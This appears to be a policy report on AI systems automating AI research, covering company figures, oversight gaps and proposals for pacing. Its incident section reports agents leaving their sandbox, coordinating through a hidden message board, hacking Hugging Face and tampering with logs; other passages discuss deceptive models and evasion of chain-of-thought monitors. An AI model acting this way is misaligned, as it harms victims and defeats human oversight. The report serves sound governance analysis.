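# AI systems that build other AI systems: how the capability could spread and how it might be governed

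## What it means for AI to build AI, and how much of it happens now

Automated AI development is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces the idea to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist. Good wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would bring on an "intelligence explosion". People now use the phrase to mean a large acceleration of AI progress, with years of advances compressed into months or less. The idea was speculative for decades, but it became a practical matter in 2025 and 2026, as AI companies handed more and more of their programming to agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code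 editor.

Most of this has happened inside frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models at a given time. Training such a model takes scarce specialists and a great deal of compute (processing power, mostly from specialised chips), so policymakers have been able to concentrate on a few firms. If AI systems can do the specialists' work, there may be more AI builders, meaning people, companies, states or agents able to produce or substantially improve a capable AI system. These could include small firms, government ministries, hobbyists and even self-sovereign agents, which pay for their own compute and which no person owns or can readily switch off.

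People disagree about whether AI development will be automated and about what to do if it is. Some would restrict and slow automated development. Others would let the capability spread and focus on defences, or would regulate the businesses that use it. Some worry most about power concentrating in a few hands. They all rely on estimates of how much of the work AI does today, which differ partly because people count different things.

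### The steps that produce a model

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers choose a design and data, and an automated training process repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model's outputs fit the data better.

Much other work surrounds that process. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks in six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate). It is modelled on O\*NET, the catalogue of job tasks that economists use to track automation. Toner and colleagues divide the work more roughly, between research scientists, who choose hypotheses, design experiments and interpret surprising results, and research engineers, who write the code, fix the bugs and keep the experiments from crashing. AI has taken on much more of the engineers' work than of the scientists'.

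People still make most of the decisions about which change to a model might help, which result deserves a follow-up and where to use the compute. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), high-level planning was still a minimal share of what its researchers' coding agents produced as of August 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to test this kind of judgement for *When AI builds itself*. Staff picked 129 moments when one of the company's researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the human's step and the model's. It preferred the best model's step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These figures are skewed in the models' favour because Anthropic had selected moments where the human did badly.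 On another 127 moments where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

The change is largest in coding. An Anthropic engineer now typically supplies a goal, and Claude works out the method, writes the program and runs it. People direct and review the work, and Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they go into the codebase.

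**Data.** Developers use language models at massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions to problems, both of which once took human judgement. Developers also use the models to build practice environments, which are simulated tasks that a model learns from by trial and error. One employee of a frontier developer told the CSET workshop that he was generating about a thousand of these environments with internal AI tools, far more than he could have made himself.

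**Experiments.** Developers test ideas at small scale before an expensive training run. AI is very good at this when someone has fixed the goal in advance. With every release, Anthropic asks its new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

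**Training.** The main training run feeds the model a huge amount of data on a large cluster of chips, and people have to watch it for signs of failure. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that this monitoring relies on rules of thumb and improvised interventions, and that there is little data on how well AI does it. The available evidence is mostly anecdotal. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours. Anthropic would have expected this to take two to three days. People still make the large decisions, and at OpenAI they choose whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

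**Post-training** is the further, more targeted training, often called fine-tuning, that developers give a model after its main training run. Without it, a model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions or solve problems in a useful way. PostTrainBench tests how well AI agents can do this step. An agent gets a small open-weight model, meaning a model whose weights anyone may download, and has to fine-tune it to score as high as possible on one test, in mathematics, coding or health for example. Its score is measured against that of the version the model's own developers tuned for release. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark gives the scores for spring 2026, averaged over four small models and seven tests. The best agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, reached 25% to 28%, and the human-tuned versions reached 51%.

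The agents achieved only half the human score, even though they had the easier target. They could aim at one test at a time, while the professionals were tuning a model for general use. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built stronger models since then, so the April score is best treated as a lower bound on what agents can do at the end of 2026.

Finally, developers **evaluate** what they have made. AI does a good deal of this too, including grading the evidence about its own progress, but people decide which results to believe. In Anthropic's data, Claude judges whether a Claude coding session succeeded, and OpenAI uses an AI classifier for the same purpose.

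### Assisting, leading and working alone

The phrase "AI builds AI" causes much confusion because it is used for three different situations. In the mildest, AI assists developers who lead the work. In the second, AI leads a task and a person supervises. In the third, AI produces its own successor without human help.

Epoch AI's rating scale makes the boundaries more exact. Each task in its list gets a score from 0 to 5:

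| Level | Division of the work |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | AI is an occasional convenience, for looking things up or polishing text |
| 2 | AI speeds up parts of the task; a human drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | AI does large chunks under close direction; a human makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| 4 | AI completes most of the task from a general request; a human supervises, corrects and approves |
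| 5 | AI works from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

At levels 1 to 3 the AI assists, and at level 4 it leads under supervision. To build its successor alone, an AI system would need to reach level 5 on every essential task, including deciding what to build, so level 5 on a single task falls far short. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are quite subjective, and that future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble the human workflow, which a list of human tasks would miss.

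Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system helps build a better successor, which then does the same. Anthropic reserves the term for the extreme case, in which a system designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and says it has not reached that point. Under the looser definition, in which the system only has to help, the loop is already running, since frontier developers use each generation of models to build the next.

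The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Anthropic's essay a "bait and switch", Tom's Hardware reports, because the company had shown faster coding under human direction but no system improving itself. He is right that the two are different, but the number of AI builders can grow even if no system improves itself. If a few people supervising agents at level 4 can do what once took a large research staff, the shortage of specialists will no longer keep newcomers out, even though a human still approves every step.

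### What the companies report

The most quoted figure comes from Anthropic, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company counts lines that reach production and that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generates 75% of new code at Google and that engineers approve it.

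Line counts are a poor measure of how much of the thinking is done by AI rather than by engineers. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a more direct measure, an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, using Epoch AI's scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude worked at level 4, "leads", on 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. So roughly two thirds was at level 3, where AI does large pieces under close human direction. Claude was writing at least four fifths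 of the code but leading only about a quarter of the work, so the code figure alone would overstate its role. The growth since February is striking if the index is sound, but that is hard to judge from outside because Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take an experienced person several days. The same publication reports that over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours included at least one human intervention. OpenAI adds that more complex tasks need more steering, so tasks of several days presumably need more than these did. By mid-August the company's research organisation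 was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure measures running time, and an agent can run for a long time without producing anything of value.

Every number in this account of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI comes from the companies themselves, which have products to sell. They publish caveats, often good ones, but outsiders cannot repeat the counts.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It published its findings on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the summary in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers remain in control and use AI largely as a research assistant, though METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions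 will soon play a larger role. METR also judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Employees who used the most capable unreleased model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI.

That last number deserves little weight because it comes from informal Slack polls and interviews. Developers also tend to overrate how much AI helps them. Anthropic gave this reason for discounting an earlier poll of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was a fourfold gain.

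METR's broader findings are more valuable, but readers have to take them largely on trust because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed in reply that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He reads METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

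Researchers disagree somewhat about how near that point is. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that the relevant skills of publicly available models are also getting harder to measure.

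### Research from start to finish

One trial at Anthropic suggests that AI can sometimes carry out a whole piece of research, within limits. The shares of code AI writes and tasks it does don't measure this ability.

In the trial, which the company published in April 2026, a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The strong model does better when it trains on correct answers than the weak supervisor does by itself, and the trial measured how much of that gap each team closed. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of it in about a week. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another, closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to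 production-scale models.

Anthropic reports that Claude's judgement in choosing goals still falls well short, in both engineering and research. The company says people are, for now, better at picking problems worth solving, knowing which results to trust and seeing when an approach leads nowhere.

A single trial reported by the company that built the agents is thin evidence, but it fits Anthropic's speed-up test. Claude does very well when a person has set the goal and progress toward it can be measured numerically, and less well when it has to choose the goal itself. How much this weakness holds AI back depends on how much of AI research has set, measurable goals. Clark thinks most of it does, because the field advances mainly by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and new ideas on the order of the transformer (the design behind current language models) appear only every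 few years.

Better data might narrow the disagreement. Chan and colleagues, several of them at the research group GovAI, complain that the existing evidence consists mainly of benchmarks, which focus on software engineering and neglect the choice of research ideas. They want companies to track how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes on capital, and how often AI systems subvert the work. They would also track what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much human understanding and control the research process needs and how much it gets.

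Toner and colleagues are less hopeful that measurement will settle the matter. The workshop's participants tended to fall into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very high degrees of automation and the other expecting slower progress that levels off much earlier. Because the camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works, each can interpret the same new data as consistent with its own view.

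### What can spread

Automated AI development can spread to more people by several routes. The most obvious is through a model's weights, which are files. Whoever holds them can run and modify the model without its developer's help. Once the developer has published the weights or a thief has copied them, nobody can recall the copies.

Methods and tools spread separately, through papers, public code and people who change jobs. They include training recipes, the software that turns a model into an agent, and the many small tricks that make experiments cheaper. Frontier developers guard some of them closely. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment partly by arguing that the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

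The remaining route is paid access, in which the customer uses the model over the internet without receiving its weights, and the provider can monitor that use and cut it off. A model accessed this way can still help build another one. In PostTrainBench, for example, agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models retrain small open-weight models.

This kind of access is fairly cheap. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use was using a little over $600 of model output a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and researchers in the top tenth were using more than $7,000. A small business could afford $600 a day for at least some of its staff, but not the compute to train a frontier model from scratch, so for now it can mostly just improve models that others have trained.

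Such a customer might be a human-AI company, in which a few people direct AI agents that do most of the work. Anthropic believes that a 100-person firm can increasingly do the work of a 1,000-person firm, and Clark expects a new generation of companies that spend heavily on computing and employ few people.

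## Why many AI builders are harder to oversee than a few

Legislators wrote the current laws on powerful AI with a few large companies in mind. These companies are easy to find, train new models rarely and at great expense, release them on known dates, and employ people who can answer for them. If many more people can build capable models, regulators will be less able to rely on any of this. Most of the resulting problems would arise even if every new builder meant well.

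### What present rules assume

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) on those with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this class includes any model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The duties begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, as EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

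On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which bases developers' duties on both compute and revenue. The law defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains such a model and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents and publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model or "substantially" modifies an old one. From 2028, large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. California and New York use the same two thresholds, though New York also requires more than $100 million in compute costs, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*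 (2026).

Sparing small firms paperwork is a good reason to have these thresholds, but compute and revenue are only proxies for danger. A start-up with little revenue is exempt from the Illinois audit even if its model is as capable as any other, and the compute threshold becomes a less reliable measure of danger as capable models take less compute to train.

Current frameworks also assume that a responsible person is watching. One example, cited in a National Law Review article, is the voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, which calls for organisations to decide who oversees an AI system and to keep the ability to shut it down. According to the article, this works only if the overseers understand the system, tests predict how it will behave in use, and someone can intervene in time. When one model makes the important decisions about the next, that person may intervene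 too late.

### More builders, faster changes and too much to read

Only a handful of models exceed Illinois's compute threshold today. Analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Governments supervise far more banks than that, but a serious inspection of an AI developer takes a lot of skilled work. At the pace of METR's eleven-week review of Anthropic, a single team would take about 42 years to review 200 developers.

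Governments also oversee huge numbers of restaurants with only occasional inspections. This works because one bad kitchen can harm only a limited number of people. Occasional inspections would not be enough if one careless AI builder could cause a catastrophe.

Reviews are also slow compared with AI development. The EU's duties depend on a model reaching the market, and the Illinois transparency report depends on deployment. This suits a developer that trains a model for months and then releases it. But a developer can also improve the same model repeatedly through post-training, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out, and can use each improved system in its own research almost at once. The paper estimates that, after full automation, AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A yearly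 audit would then cover ten years' worth of progress at today's pace. The estimate assumes that past returns to research effort continue and that nothing else, such as a shortage of compute for experiments, slows progress. It also relies on limited data, so it is better read as a warning about yearly audits than as a forecast.

Much of this work happens before a release, or without one. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report. Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* partly addresses this by including a developer's "development, storage, use" of a frontier model in its definition of catastrophic risk.

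Many agents could also write far more than people can read. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, imagines 10,000 agents that each produce about 1,000 tokens a second, or close to a trillion tokens a day in total (a token is a word or part of a word). A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that output.

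Lermen's example is a large laboratory with ten agents for every human reader, but a one-person company running ten agents day and night would be in the same position. Practice has not reached this ratio yet. At OpenAI in August, it was about three to one.

Overseers can rely on samples or summaries if these would reveal a problem, but at this volume the summaries have to come from other AI systems. Some of these systems monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. Lermen warns that models don't always do their real reasoning in that text, and that an automated researcher looking for efficiency might adopt designs that don't use readable text at all. People also tend to stop double-checking once the first few outputs prove correct, a pattern that researchers have documented in other kinds of automation.

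### Whose model is it?

An overseer who finds a dangerous model will want to know where it came from. This is simple if one company trained it from scratch, but harder if a builder tuned an existing model, merged several by combining their weights, or distilled one by training a new model on its answers. Distillation can pass on an ability without the safeguards that came with it. Lermen cites work by Kaunismaa and colleagues, who tuned open-weight models on a frontier model's chemistry answers. The tuned models gained dangerous chemistry skills even though the frontier model had safeguards.

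In the EU, someone who modifies a general-purpose model, for example by tuning it, legally becomes its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model to that extent takes on all the duties that apply to providers of such models. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general-purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson says that many European businesses modify models rather than develop them, and that those making small changes "should not be unduly burdened".

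That is a fair aim, but small changes can add up. If ten tuners in turn each use a tenth of the original compute on the same model, they double the compute that has gone into it, and none of them becomes its provider. If a tuner doesn't know how much compute the original took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10^23 for an ordinary general-purpose one, according to the law firm Freshfields. The tuner still has to know which class the original belonged to. For a model merged from several others, it isn't obvious which models' compute should count.

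Responsibility is split in the same way. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the supplier of a model keeps the duties that concern the model, and a company that builds it into a product takes on the duties that concern the finished system. When a consortium develops a model, the coordinator is typically the provider, according to Freshfields.

These rules assign the legal duties, but they don't bring the information together. The model's maker knows how training went, the tuner knows what changed, the company hosting the model sees how much compute it uses, and the user knows what task the agent received. Each may know too little to recognise a problem, and each can reasonably assume that someone else is watching. The National Law Review article proposes adapting a rule from stockbroking, so that each firm would name a senior person who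 answers for its highly autonomous systems and has the authority to pause them. That could help within a firm, however the law assigns liability for damage. It wouldn't help with a self-sovereign agent, which has no firm to name such a person.

Competition makes these problems worse because testing takes time. A builder that spends a month testing a new agent loses a month to any rival that skips the testing. A few large developers can watch one another and agree on limits, but hundreds of small ones would find that much harder. Careful builders may also lose business to careless ones unless customers can tell them apart.

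### Human checking as the scarce input

These difficulties can be described as a shortage of human verification, meaning people's capacity to check that work is right and take responsibility for it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that verification becomes the economy's scarce input as AI makes tasks cheap to carry out.

In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as compute and accumulated knowledge grow. But the cost of verifying the result falls slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time and experience and on how long the consequences take to appear. They call the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap", and expect it to widen.

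Tasks fall into four groups, depending on how easily they can be automated and checked. Some are cheap to automate and check, and AI is clearly useful for these. Others are hard to automate but can be checked, so people still do them for now. A few can be neither automated nor checked. The dangerous group is tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm that hands these tasks to unchecked agents keeps the savings, while much of the risk falls on other people. As with pollution, deploying unverified systems can therefore be rational for each firm even when it is bad for everyone overall.

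Catalini and colleagues also think the supply of competent checkers will shrink. People become experts by doing routine work, so a firm that automates its junior jobs stops producing the seniors who could review an agent's output. The remaining experts write down what they know, which helps train the AI systems that replace them. As evidence, they cite a 2025 finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16%, relative to others, in the occupations most exposed to AI. This fits the theory, but it only covers employment, and it will take years to see whether expertise declines too.

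The economists warn that the obvious remedy, using AI to check AI, could create a false sense of safety. The agent and the automated auditor may have learned from much the same material and share the same blind spots, so the auditor would pass exactly the errors that the agent is prone to make.

This is a theoretical model, and its conclusion follows largely from the assumption that verification stays expensive. In practice, verification is often easy. A person can run a program's tests in seconds, and software can check a formal mathematical proof line by line. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first AI products to spread widely were the ones whose output people could judge at a glance. They also name forces that could narrow the gap. Better monitoring tools could summarise an agent's behaviour in a form an expert can follow, simulated practice could train new experts faster, and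 developers could design systems to default to caution when oversight lapses. They also expect trustworthy verification to become a competitive advantage, which would reverse some of the pressure on careful firms.

Still, the argument seems right about the work that matters most for oversight. It is easy to check that a new model runs faster, but much harder to check that it will behave well in situations nobody has tested, and there is no equivalent of a proof checker for that. Human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, which has far more expert reviewers than a ten-person company could hire. If AI builders multiply faster than competent reviewers, each reviewer will have to cover more builders or leave some unreviewed.

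### Small errors over many generations

Clark uses some simple arithmetic to show why a nearly perfect safety method may not be good enough when AI systems build their own successors. Suppose a method for keeping a model aligned, meaning that the model pursues what its developers intend, works 99.9% of the time in each generation. The chance that it has worked every time is 0.999 multiplied by itself once per generation:

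- after 50 generations, 0.999^50 ≈ 95%
- after 500 generations, 0.999^500 ≈ 61%

The result is very sensitive to the starting figure. If a method works 99% of the time, its success rate falls to 61% after only 50 generations.

Five hundred generations is a long way off at present. It would take 83 years at one generation every two months, though less than ten at one a week. The larger problem is that the example assumes errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

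Errors probably would not be independent, because each model inherits data, code and methods from the one before. If failures cluster, Clark's figure is too pessimistic. In the extreme case, a method either works for a whole line of models or fails throughout it, and 99.9% of lines would stay sound indefinitely. The failing lines would be in serious trouble, however, because an automated checker descended from the same models might have the same fault. Chan and colleagues worry that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors, so that one failure leads to more. Reliability also might not stay at 99.9%. Clark's broader worry is that methods that work now may break once the systems are much smarter than their supervisors.

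The assumption that nobody corrects errors matters more. Suppose developers have a one-in-ten chance, in each generation, of finding and repairing a fault. In the long run, about 99% of models would be sound (0.1 divided by 0.101). Even fairly poor correction stops the decline, provided developers can still notice a fault and the faulty model cannot prevent the repair.

Having more builders makes correction harder. A company can withdraw a model that only it holds, but not the copies and descendants of an open-weight one. More builders also create more chances for something to go wrong. A hundred separate lines of 50 generations each make 5,000 generations. If each generation is 99.9% reliable and errors are independent, the chance that none of them fails is below 1%.

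### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 provides some uncomfortable evidence about how quickly developers notice a fault. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in environments that were supposed to keep the agents apart and offline. The agents found ways to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

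OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board that week and that 700 of them joined the attack. They sent some 70,000 messages, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

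OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) supply most of the dates on which people noticed something:

| Date | Who noticed what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the board and let the evaluation continue |
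| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage; the leaders of the response don't know how much the agents are communicating |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert flags unusual activity involving credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
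| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI, which was running the attackers, did. OpenAI had signs of trouble nearly eight weeks before it understood what was happening, but different people had seen different signs and nobody put them together. The programmer Simon Willison drew up a timeline from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. According to his *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that it already had.

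OpenAI's own records contained much of the evidence. While the attack was under way, one agent described it in its chain of thought as "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI later reviewed such records and found that unauthorised communication had been rising during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Neither people nor automated systems were reading the records closely enough for the company to act in time. Some agents also tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions, so the records were not entirely safe.

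The incident also bears on Clark's two assumptions. The agents' errors were far from independent, because agents shared discoveries and adopted one another's goals. Training had rewarded some of the underlying behaviour, which may have made it more likely. But OpenAI did correct the fault after identifying it. It quarantined the main model's weights, delayed other training runs and put more compute into monitoring.

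This case may not be typical, because ordinary agents work under tighter limits. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards, set them hacking tasks that may have had no solution, and allowed some of them far more reasoning than its customers can buy. But Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models hacked real systems during testing too, so OpenAI's carelessness can't be the whole explanation. The main model was also an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, so a review triggered by release would not have caught it.

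OpenAI made, tuned, hosted and used this model itself, and it still took weeks to see what its agents were doing. Its size did help afterwards, because investigators had one company to question, and Forlini reports that it gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts. If the agents had belonged to an unknown builder on rented computers, Hugging Face might have spotted the intrusion just as early, but there might have been no one to hand over the records or quarantine the model. OpenAI expects many models outside the company, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

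## The case for restricting and pacing automated AI development

Supporters of restriction and pacing want to act while there are only a few AI builders, to avoid having to oversee many later. They want to limit how fast those few automate their research, which is what they mean by "pacing", and to keep the most capable models and chips from others until defences are ready. Most of them don't want AI development to stop.

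### Why act early

The strongest argument for acting early is that a government can relax AI restrictions it imposed too soon, but it can't recall model weights after someone has published or stolen them.

Waiting also makes agreement harder, because more developers gain the capability. Five developers checking each other's compliance with a limit would need ten pairwise arrangements, while 200 would need 19,900. A regulator could check all 200, but it would have to find them first, and even one holdout might cause a catastrophe.

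*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which presents the conclusions of a two-day workshop of 20 experts, gives a reason for urgency specific to AI that can do AI research. An ordinary stolen model slowly goes out of date, but a thief could use a stolen automated researcher to build better models without a skilled workforce. A model that copied itself out of a company could also keep improving, and might become dangerous only months or years later.

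Defences may also take longer to build than attacks. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time.

Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that extra time has also become more useful. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how this happens. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face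 could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. That timeline is his own judgement and shouldn't be given much weight, but the argument for using the time well doesn't depend on it.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that making AI widely available could also strengthen defences, share its benefits and keep power from concentrating. They still recommend caution once models can rapidly improve to the point where they could cause extreme catastrophes, until someone has shown that society can withstand attacks involving these models.

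### Knowing how automated the research is

A limit tied to the level of automation is useless if nobody outside the company knows that level. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, finds no systematic reporting on how much of the work AI does, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how many improvements come from AI's ideas. Because of this uncertainty, the paper favours policies that would work well whether progress is fast or slow.

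Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, make visibility the first of their three priorities for governments. The other two are steering and constraining an intelligence explosion, and preparing society to adapt to one. They suggest that companies report to governments and outside auditors on how likely an explosion is, whether one has begun, and how well people oversee the AI systems doing the research.

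Some of these figures would help settle how fast research could accelerate. The paper models progress after full automation with a short equation:

growth rate of AI software = c × A^(λ − β)

Here A is the quality of the software, c is a constant, λ measures how much progress extra research labour brings, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, because each improvement then adds enough automated labour to outweigh the growing difficulty, and fades if r is below 1.

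In past data from three areas of AI research, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, which is the basis for the paper's tenfold speed-up. But the 90% ranges for r run from 0.38 to 3.2 across the three areas, and two of them include values below 1. Companies could help narrow these ranges by reporting how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers.

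The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would leave most such technical reporting voluntary. It wants Congress to require companies to report serious incidents, publish the documents that set out how a model should behave, and disclose how they manage the risks of automation. It also wants legal protection for whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, even if it involves a model they use only internally. According to the institute, neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack.

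Reports still depend on the company that writes them. Amodei therefore proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders from groups such as METR who would have roughly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as it happens. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's commitment to this in September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

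The results so far are mixed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises both companies for letting evaluators in, but says they have not provided the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment also suggest that there are limits on what companies will share. An evaluator who sees the evidence but can't publish it may still be able to warn a regulator, if the law gives the regulator a right to hear it.

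### What happens at a threshold

Supporters of pacing disagree about when limits should begin. Clymer and colleagues define two thresholds. A developer reaches the first when losing its AI agents would slow its software research more than losing half of its engineers and researchers. The median estimate in Anthropic's staff poll was a fourfold gain in output from AI. Anthropic discounts the poll, but if that estimate were accurate, losing the agents would cut output by three quarters, and the company would probably be past the first threshold.

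The other threshold concerns danger more directly. A developer reaches it when AI agents could quickly, for example within a year, improve enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. This must be possible with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills, and with less than 100 times the compute of a current frontier training run.

Before the first threshold, developers should understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and be able to detect agents that misuse compute. Before the second, they should tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks and be able to stop outsiders and their own AI systems from stealing the software. The workshop intended its thresholds as deadlines for preparation, and reaching one would not automatically trigger a limit.

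The Institute for Progress proposes a plan that would be closer to an automatic trigger. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for AI testing, would work with companies and outside experts on guidelines for which kinds of automated research carry severe risks, and at what level. If a developer crossed such a threshold, the government would consider encouraging it to move compute and researchers from the risky work to safety research, society's defences, or diffusion (running existing models for customers and building new applications).

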